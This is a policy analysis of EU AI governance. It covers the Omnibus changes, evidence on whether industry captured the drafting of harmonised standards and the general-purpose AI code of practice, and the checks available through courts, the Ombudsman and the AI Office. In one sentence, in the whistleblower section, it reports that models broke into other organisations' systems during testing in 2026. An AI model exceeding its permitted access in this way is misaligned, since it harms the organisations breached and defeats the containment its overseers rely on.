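The Omnibus was the EU's fastest update, and it mostly reduced what companies have to do. It postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features used only for convenience. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only support that knowledge. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main AI Act rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission estimated that its original proposal would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million.

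Parliament and the Council made some rules stricter and refused to relax others. The AI Office gained powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties when it supervises AI systems. The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that companies had themselves exempted from the high-risk class, but Parliament and the Council kept the duty and shortened the registration form.

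Speed doesn't reliably favour either side. The legislators could postpone a duty quickly because changing a date requires no measurements. They could ban "nudification" apps almost as quickly because most people agree the practice is wrong and a lawyer can describe it. An accuracy standard takes years, whether it turns out strict or lenient, because somebody first has to work out how to measure accuracy.

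Leaving a rule unchanged can also make regulation stricter or looser, depending on the rule. An unchanged compute threshold covers more developers as larger training runs become common. But a missing standard gave legislators a reason to free the maker of the CV sorter from its duties for another 16 months.

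## Have developers captured the drafting?

People who say that AI developers have captured the drafting may mean that developers have too many representatives taking part, that the text moved toward what developers wanted, or that the public was harmed as a result. Campaigners and companies often argue as if settling one of these claims settled the others. Each needs its own evidence, and there is far more evidence about the text than about any harm to the public.

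### What would count as capture

Academic definitions of capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a well-known review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". By that definition, a consumer group that got one sentence added to a standard would have captured it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition, which requires that the outcome go against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers produced it. This excludes lenient rules that officials would have written anyway and successful lobbying for rules that help the public.

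Having a majority of the experts on a committee gives companies only an opportunity to shape the text. Measuring that opportunity requires knowing who employs each expert, who votes and who writes the drafts. Showing that the text changed in the companies' favor requires successive drafts and every side's requests, including those that failed. Showing that the public lost is harder still, because it requires a view of the public interest that doesn't depend on who asked for a rule, and some idea of what the rejected wording would have achieved.

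Capture can also make rules stricter. In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 model, established companies want heavy regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Later writers added the case in which companies weaken the rules, which is the one that worries most critics of the AI Act. A large developer could gain both ways, from vague safety duties and from paperwork that only a big compliance department can handle.

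Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one with a group, in January and February 2024 to find out how companies were influencing American AI policy. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most were American, though four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

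Agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academics came up in ten, control of information in nine, and influence through the media and the social or intellectual status of industry figures in seven each. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

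Yet most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, but only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. The study is good evidence of what well-placed outsiders saw companies doing early in 2024. It can't show whether the companies' efforts worked, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers.

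Some later studies are less cautious. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the AI Act, the code of practice and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, and concluded that the large technology companies had become "co-stewards" of regulation. The term fits fairly well, since signatories of the code write their own risk tiers. But comparing finished documents can't show how they would have differed without the companies' involvement.

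### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the high-risk standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and adding others those people named. It found 143 people. According to its *Bias baked in* (2025), 54 of them represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, about 13 people, worked for American companies.

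The committee's own figures look very different. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation leads, sent out a questionnaire. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. In January of that year, however, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

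Both counts could be accurate, because the results depend heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporations alone employed 38 per cent of the people the campaigners found. The campaigners' four groups leave out 29 people, who may include public officials and staff of standards bodies. If none of those 29 worked for industry, only seven of the 24 consultants would have had to call themselves "independent" for the same 143 people to produce the committee's result.

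The two counts probably didn't cover the same people either. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts at the time, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57 of them. If there were exactly 200 experts, the share from companies and consultancies could have been between 39 and 68 per cent, depending on who was missing. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work online. A trade unionist may have more reason than an engineer at IBM to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness, and the Commission didn't say how many experts had answered it.

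Outsiders can't determine whether developers have captured the drafting, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission says it can't see the experts' employers there either. Consultants don't have to name their clients publicly, so outsiders can't distinguish a consultant paid by Microsoft from one paid by a hospital. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings.

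### Votes and pens

Even a perfect list of members would be a poor guide to influence, because the national standards bodies cast the votes. Each body decides its position in its own committee, and the few membership lists that exist suggest industry is stronger in those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee from industry. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office, while a small company with an office only in Germany can join just the German one.

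One expert told the campaigners about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". The expert is anonymous, but a former representative of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, described similar cases under her own name. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed, but they can still choose when to press a point and when to drop it.

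Very few people write the standards. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 members keep track of the work and at most five write. A company with a full-time standards team can easily supply one of the five. Work often begins with an open call for text, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the first draft.

Smaller organisations hold some of these positions too. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

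### What it costs to take part

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and their organisations may have to pay a membership fee to the national standards body. The time required is probably a larger burden. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation said that following the work and collecting her members' comments was "a full-time job". Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

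The EU pays four organisations to take part in standardisation on behalf of groups that are usually under-represented. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants are:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

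These sums add up to about €4.2 million and cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to cement, so AI gets only part of them. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. The comparison is loose, because that money went mainly on lobbying over laws rather than standards.

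A Commission evaluation found that the grants cover most of what the four organisations spend on taking part. But the organisations have no vote on the drafts and no automatic seat at ISO and IEC, where experts write many of the texts that JTC 21 later adapts.

Complaints about unequal participation also come from people close to industry. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, report an imbalance of participation and influence in the standards committees, along with high yearly compliance costs. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI association. The three worry that standards will become a barrier for start-ups, which is closer to Stigler's kind of capture than the campaigners'. The small company that makes the CV sorter could suffer if large competitors wrote a standard around procedures they already had.

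### Why numbers didn't win the fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Large companies lost the clearest test so far of their strength in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality-management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. But the Commission rejected the international standard, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

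That dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the global level, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised a similar suspicion about AI standards bodies. Neither source proves intent. But late standards later became a reason to postpone the high-risk duties by 16 months, so a company could benefit from a long argument in the committee even if it lost.

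### Who got to talk to the authors of the code

Nobody voted on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, so access to the independent chairs who wrote it mattered. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had this access through separate workshops and most others did not. Fifteen of those on the invitation list, nearly half, were American companies.

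Some 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for the questions they liked, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react with emojis. According to the investigators' sources, the organisers didn't share the minutes of the developers' workshops, though they had promised to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

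The timetable also favoured large teams. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 19 December 2024 and comments were due by 15 January, which gave participants 27 days over Christmas. They had 19 days for the next draft. A company with a policy department could divide up the work, whereas many non-profits had one or two people following the whole process.

The Commission rejected the criticism. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said no one had received any "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered developers and member states dedicated workshops and said that the chairs "plan to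 invite" civil society to additional ones.

A better defence would have been that Article 56 gives developers a larger role than civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but most of them never got to speak to the chairs in a small meeting.

Access seems to have narrowed further toward the end. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct loss of transparency from around the third draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), an opinion piece, alleges that a few American companies had exclusive access to the latest text in the final weeks. It doesn't name a source for this, though Nemitz is a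 former director at the Commission.

The two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the AI Office, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). One consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A slanted summary could matter when hundreds of submissions arrive at once, but the investigators didn't present an example of one.

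### What changed between the drafts

The second draft of the code is the best starting point for a comparison because developers lobbied hard against it and the chairs then made many changes. The main source for the requests in the table is Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. The account of the final text relies largely on Torchio and Goodger.

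| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Developers' request | Civil society's or rightsholders' request | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Preliminary examples, with more to come | None known on this point; Meta called the whole draft overreach | None known on this point | None |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must address | Make it optional | Keep it mandatory | Not one of the four risks that every signatory must cover |
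| Outside evaluation | A commitment to external risk assessment | Resisted it | Independent checks | Required, with an exception for models "similarly safe" to compliant ones |
| Copyright | Checks on datasets from third parties; lawful access to works | No duty to prove compliance | Disclosure of every work used in training | Measures mostly limited to web crawling |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to protect them | None known | Restore the protection | No separate commitment |

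The critics' strongest example is the treatment of discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move it to the optional list of risks. The third draft did so, placing it among "other types of risk for potential consideration". Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that Reporters Without Borders left the talks over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry".

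The critics then regained part of what they had lost. The chairs dropped the optional list from the final code, which requires signatories to analyse systematically whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic. The code also mentions risks to fundamental rights among those to consider. Torchio and Goodger still want the AI Office to add discrimination explicitly.

The companies did, however, have a respectable legal argument. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a model needs very little capability to discriminate. A CV sorter built on a small, old model could unfairly reject applicants from one ethnic group, and the Act deals with that through its high-risk rules. The chairs could therefore have reached the same result without lobbying.

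The second draft expected developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but the third only required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the stricter version would reverse the burden of proof. According to Torchio and Goodger, the final code does put that burden on developers, but mainly for material they collect by crawling the web. It largely leaves out other sources, such as what users post on a company's own platform. The companies therefore seem to have limited the scope of the burden without avoiding it altogether.

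In the second draft, the chairs wrote that they expected the final version of the code to contain more detailed performance indicators, and that the code should allow "rapid updating" of them. But by March they had removed all of the indicators. LexisNexis (2025) described the removal as giving developers room in how they achieve the code's aims. The chairs presented the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as an effort to streamline and simplify.

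Outside evaluation stayed in the text, although a non-profit representative told the investigators that industry had pushed back against it. Evaluators get free access to the most capable versions of a model. The exception for "similarly safe" models could become a loophole, but Torchio and Goodger think companies may seldom use it because they want each new release to differ from the last.

On four of the five subjects, then, the final text suited developers better than the second draft did. Their requests may have caused the changes, since the companies lobbied early in 2025 and the third draft followed in March, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Commission was also turning toward deregulation in those months, and in February its technology chief promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The American government's letter against the code became public only in late April,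 so it is more likely to have affected the final version than the third draft.

Five subjects are also a small sample, given that the first draft alone drew 354 survey responses, and a slanted one, because campaigners naturally look for requests that succeeded. A fair test would list what every group asked for and count how often each got it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2006 American study titled *A Bias Towards Business?* That is the right question to ask about the code, but nobody seems to have answered it.

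### The evidence against capture

Meta refused to sign the finished code, which would be odd if the company had dictated it. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, months before there was a final text. If so, the refusal is weak evidence about the code's contents. But Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported a day after the code was published that Meta was still deciding, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's earlier position as a refusal to sign without significant changes. On that account, Meta asked for changes, got some and still found them insufficient.

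Companies can also influence a code by threatening not to sign it. One civil society representative thought that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Google's decision to sign, after it had cast doubt on its participation, fits that description. A code can move toward what the companies want without satisfying all of them.

Industry also argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, and some independent experts agreed, according to Torchio and Goodger. If they were right, removing the excess only brought the code back to what Parliament and the Council had agreed, and the public lost nothing it was legally entitled to. Nemitz and Oueslati reply that companies call new rules unworkable almost by habit. Google once claimed it couldn't handle requests to remove search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", and now handles hundreds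 of thousands.

Several duties that developers did not want stayed in. Signatories must accept outside evaluation, publish summaries of their safety documents and report serious incidents. They must also address harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list of risks.

### Can anyone else write the tests?

The best argument for having so many company experts is that other people would write tests that don't work. Suppose a committee of lawyers and campaigners required the CV sorter's maker to report the tool's error rate for each ethnic group. An engineer would point out that most applicants never state their ethnicity, so the company would have to collect that sensitive data, estimate ethnicity from names or use a special test set. Each method produces different errors, and someone who has tried them will know which are tolerable.

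The Commission gave the Ombudsman a similar argument. It said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

An engineer who knows which test is workable also knows which one is cheap for her employer, and the rest of the committee can't easily tell the two apart. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds". The staffer compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military, which always has more of them. A consumer group can argue that 70 per cent accuracy for one ethnic group is unacceptable, but it will struggle once the discussion turns to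 how to estimate ethnicity from surnames.

Some experts would keep drawing on industry's knowledge but end its control over standards. Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should itself preside over politically disputed standards and issue them as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. A panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) seems to have made the same distinction. It gave an average score of 3.56 to standardisation with industry as a way to keep EU rules up to date, but only 1.95 to the statement that the EU should continue to rely on self-regulation through standards and codes.

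### How far each claim holds

Industry is most clearly over-represented in the drafting of the code. Developers had regular small meetings with the drafters, while civil society had one, late in the process. In JTC 21, companies and consultancies may or may not have a majority, but civil society is plainly a small minority in the national committees whose membership is known, and those committees decide the votes. How large industry's share should be is a separate question. Few people would object if half of the experts came from companies and a third came from consumer groups and unions with the time to read every draft.

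The claim that the code moved toward developers is well supported for the change from the second draft to the third, and weaker for the final version, which restored a little of what the third had removed. Corporate influence is the most likely explanation for the change on discrimination, given the identical requests, and a plausible one for the change on copyright. No published request can be connected to the changes to the indicators and the whistleblower commitment. Outsiders can't compare drafts of the standards in the same way, because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential. The one well-documented dispute over the standards, about ISO/IEC 42001, went against the large companies.

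Influence counts as capture only if the public loses, and nobody has shown that the public lost here. Rightsholders lost something on copyright, but publishers are businesses protecting their own income, so their loss isn't necessarily the public's. A stricter code might also have had fewer signatories, and it is uncertain whether the public would be safer with demanding commitments from a few companies or weaker ones from many.

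The missing whistleblower commitment is the omission most likely to have caused a real loss. Torchio and Goodger warned in September 2025 that the code did too little about models still in development, and that regulators might learn of dangers too late. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. An employee with whistleblower protection might have warned the AI Office beforehand that containment was weak. But there is no evidence that anyone wanted to give such a warning and kept quiet, and the Act's research exemption would have limited what the Office could do with it.

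## Who can check or overrule the drafters?

Suppose JTC 21 finishes an accuracy standard that lets the maker of the CV sorter report a single overall error rate, and a consumer group thinks this hides unfair treatment of an ethnic minority. No higher body will rewrite the standard on appeal, so the group has to find an institution with some power at that stage and persuade it to act.

| Check | Who can start it | When | What it can change | Used on AI rules by early December 2026? |
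|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling on a standard | A national court hearing a lawsuit | After citation | How everyone must read the standard | Apparently not |
| Request for a free copy | Any EU citizen or resident | After citation | Who can read the standard | None apparent |
| Ombudsman inquiry | Any EU citizen, resident or organisation | At any stage | Nothing directly, since her advice isn't binding | Yes |
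| Refusal to cite a standard | The Commission | Before citation | Whether the standard gives a presumption of conformity | Apparently not for a finished standard |
| Common specification | The Commission | When standards are missing or inadequate | Supplies the missing rules | No |
| Formal objection | Parliament or a member state | After citation | The Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation | Apparently not |
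| Scientific panel's alert | The panel of independent experts | At any time | May lead to an investigation of a model | None made public |
| AI Office enforcement | The Commission | Since 2 August 2026 | What a developer must do with its model | Yes, so far through requests for information |

### The courts

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building, and the parties disagreed about a European standard for such stone. An Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Court could interpret the standard, since a private organisation had written it.

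The EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law because the standard gets its legal effect from EU law. A private body drafts the standard, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. EU law then gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

A judge hearing a case about the CV sorter could therefore ask the Court what a clause of EN 18286 requires. The answer would bind the drafters until they wrote a new edition. But the Irish case concerned only what a standard means and didn't settle whether a court may strike one down for being too lenient. Nobody appears to have brought such a case over AI, which isn't surprising because the first standard gained legal force only in October.

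The Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of harmonised standards, including some for toys. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It reasoned that if cited standards are law, people must be able to read them, and that this public interest outweighs the standards bodies' interest in selling copies.

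Michael Veale, who had questioned the legal basis of AI standards three years earlier, told Euronews that after the ruling the Commission would have to provide such standards free to people who asked. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, a rejected job applicant should be able to get a free copy. Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University expected the ruling to affect how CEN and CENELEC fund themselves, since selling standards funds part of their work.

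The ruling is much less help to someone who wants to change a draft. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only on the day of citation, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It says it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Court hasn't ruled on this. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the arguments before and after the enquiry stay private.

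### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's experts and requested the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for quality management. The Commission replied in August that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who employed the experts.

The European Commission later said that five officials from its AI Office had logins to the committee's folders on the standards bodies' platform. A login may not legally count as holding a document, but the officials can evidently read material there that outsiders can't. EU law also requires the standards bodies to send the Commission any draft standard it asks for.

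The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. They took these demands from the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened the inquiry on 26 September with a letter published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it "is not responsible for the content" of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court expected the Commission to subject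 the work to "detailed monitoring".

The Commission softened its position in February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the final text, but insisted that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies. It listed several improvements since the 2016 ruling, including a new template for its requests and guidance for officials who check standards. It had also moved its references to standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section, which fits the Court's view of what standards are.

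Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied. In an April letter, listed as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to get more openness from those bodies, and added a series of suggestions. The title of the European Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026),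 mentions the request for openness but not the finding of no maladministration.

The inquiry took 14 months. In that time, EN 18286 entered public enquiry, passed its formal vote, was published and gained legal force, so the decision came too late to affect it. The decision could still affect the standards on the other nine subjects if the Commission follows the advice soon.

The Ombudsman can issue recommendations but cannot enforce her decisions, according to Friends of the Earth Europe, which explained her role in connection with a different complaint.

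An inquiry can still bring out unpublished information. Much of what outsiders know about the Commission's review of the drafts, its observers and its reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 comes from its answers to Anjinho. These answers may be the most useful result of the case so far.

### What the Commission can do about a bad standard

The Commission has the strongest check, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it. The Commission told Anjinho that when it relied on outside consultants, poor quality discovered late commonly led to rejections or further revisions.

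The committee's delays have made it harder for the Commission to refuse a standard. If the accuracy standard arrived at the end of 2026 without separate error rates for ethnic groups, sending it back could leave companies without a usable text when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The Commission might then accept a standard that it would have rejected two years before the deadline.

Common specifications are supposed to prevent that problem by letting the European Commission write the missing rules itself. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning any. It valued standards for reflecting a consensus between industry and society, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

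The legal conditions also favour waiting. JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, which supports using Article 41, but the Commission may do so only if no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. That is difficult to argue while CEN and CENELEC say the main standards are almost finished. The Commission must also consult the AI Act's advisory forum, where CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats under Article 67 and can comment on a plan to replace them.

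A complete set of common specifications looks unlikely for now. A short set seems more plausible, for example on how to measure error rates in hiring software. A committee of member states would have to approve it, and the Commission would still have to solve the problem that delayed the experts.

### Formal objections

Parliament or any member state can formally object to a cited standard if it thinks the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the law's requirements. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Parliament has much more power over delegated acts, because it can block them.

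A restriction could still be valuable. The Commission might leave the accuracy standard in force but specify that it gives no presumption of conformity on differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. The maker of the CV sorter would keep most of the benefit but would have to justify separately how the sorter treats minorities. This would be far quicker than waiting for a second edition of the standard.

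A consumer group can't object directly, so it has to convince a government or Parliament to object. The Commission nevertheless mentioned this procedure to Anjinho as a safeguard for fundamental rights. Nobody appears to have used it against EN 18286, but a standard about how companies run their internal processes is unlikely to draw an objection. The standards on accuracy and data will be better tests of whether the safeguard works.

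### Who checks the developers of general-purpose models?

Companies write many of the details of the rules for general-purpose models in their own safety frameworks, and JTC 21 has no role in these rules. Three bodies advise the Commission on these models.

The Commission selects the experts on the **scientific panel**, who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then investigate. An alert could flag a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, but the panel can't change the threshold or a company's risk tiers. No alert has become public.

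The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state. It gives opinions and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, but since July 2026 it no longer shares the decision on whether a code of practice is adequate. The **advisory forum** includes companies, small firms, academics and civil society. It also can only advise, but a civil society group with a seat there hears directly from the AI Office, which it can't do in the Signatory Taskforce.

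The AI Office can do more than advise. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts.
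3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that refuses can be fined. These powers make the Office the only body that could tell a developer its own risk tiers are too lax and require it to address the problem. As of early December, the public record shows only the first step, the requests for information.

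The Office's safety unit has about 40 people and sent its first round of questions to more than 30 developers. That is little more than one official per company, and evaluating models and preparing court cases would also take staff time. A thorough investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic could occupy a large part of the unit for months. The independent experts could help if the Office can find enough who know frontier models well and don't work for a developer.

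Developers can defend themselves. Rijo reports that the Commission's draft procedural rules would let a company under investigation see the case file, but only through outside advisers. This would presumably protect other companies' secrets. A company can also ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce a fine, although the judges may increase it instead.

Other people have fewer options. If the maker of the CV sorter builds its product on another company's language model, Article 89 lets it complain to the AI Office about that company. A rejected applicant can complain about the CV sorter to a national authority. Neither can force the Office to open a case. A rightsholder or campaigner who thinks the code of practice is too weak can do little more than write to the Commission or the Ombudsman. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wrote to both about the missing energy data.

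### Limiting what standards may decide

The most ambitious reform would change the EU's standardisation regulation of 2012. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes listing areas in which standards may not be used to support EU law, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC also wants product laws to contain enough substance to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, would examine each new law of this kind.

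If legislators made the political choices in the law itself, that would deal with the complaint that a private committee makes them. Legislators would have to decide whether 90 per cent accuracy must hold overall or within each ethnic group, and engineers would work out how to measure it. The drawback is that Parliament and the Council would have to agree on questions they avoided in 2024, and amend the law whenever they wanted to revise their answers.

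The boundary would also be hard to draw. The method chosen to estimate ethnicity from surnames affects whose rejection counts as an error, even though the choice looks technical. A ban on standards about fundamental rights might remove half of the accuracy standard or almost none of it, depending on who interpreted the ban. BEUC's second proposal is more practical, because legislators can write a more precise duty without first separating ethical questions from engineering ones.

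The Commission published an evaluation of the 2012 regulation in June 2025, so there is some evidence for a revision, but a revision would probably come too late for the first AI standards.

### Publishing affiliations and minutes

Corporate Europe Observatory supports publishing both, and Anjinho's advice also leans towards publication. She had already raised shortcomings in the transparency of the AI standards in her annual report, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). Nobody outside can tell how many of the experts work for developers or which of them asked for a change, and publication would help with that.

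The Commission's main objection to publishing the composition of groups and the content they produce is that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. This makes sense for working drafts, because a late draft may be nearly as useful to a company as the standard it would otherwise buy. But it's hard to see how a list of members' employers would reduce sales.

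Privacy is a better argument against the list. The Commission has also cited data protection as a reason for not sharing minutes, and some experts might speak less freely if their names appeared beside every comment. The standards bodies could require anyone who joins to disclose an employer or client, and publish minutes that record each argument without naming the speaker. Outsiders would then know who took part and what the disagreements were about, though not always who made which argument.

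CEN and CENELEC reply that they have informed the public more about AI standards than about other standards, and point to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But the task group's survey of members and its proposals for making the committee more inclusive are only on the internal platform. Publishing both would take little money or effort.

The Commission might not need a new law for any of this. Its request to CEN and CENELEC already obliges them to report how they ensured fair representation, and that request expires in February 2027. A replacement request could require them to publish a breakdown of their experts by employer. The standards bodies could refuse, but they would have to turn down work they have spent more than three years on.

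### Paying experts to represent the public

Consumer groups and unions would benefit most from this reform, and the European Commission already accepts the principle. In its January 2025 reply to the campaigners, it mentioned grants for recruiting experts from societal organisations, universities and small firms, on top of its regular funding for the four official organisations (European Commission, 2025). A larger grant programme would address the shortage of people who can argue about test methods and don't work for a company that sells the product.

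Paying 20 full-time experts €100,000 a year each would give the EU two for every subject in its AI request. This would cost €2 million a year, nearly half of what the four organisations now receive for all subjects together. That is a lot for a standardisation budget, but very little compared with the harm a bad standard could do to thousands of companies and millions of job applicants.

Money wouldn't remove every obstacle. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations also struggle with how long the work takes, how the standards bodies govern themselves and a lack of standardisation skills. The new experts could help write the accuracy standard, which only a handful of people do, but they would have no vote, so national delegations could still vote for a text the experts opposed.

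Their independence would also need protection. An expert who hopes to join a large developer afterwards has a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period before such a move would help, but it would also make these experts harder to recruit.

### Reviews that start when AI improves

The Commission currently decides for itself when the compute threshold needs an update. A law could instead require a review once the best models have improved by a set amount. Industry has supported capability tests in principle. The governments that asked for a new threshold in 2025 would no longer have to wait for the Commission to decide that an update was due.

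The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 10-point trigger would start a review roughly every eight and a half months, before the Commission could finish a delegated act from the previous review. A 20-point trigger would start one about every 17 months, close to the time such an act might take.

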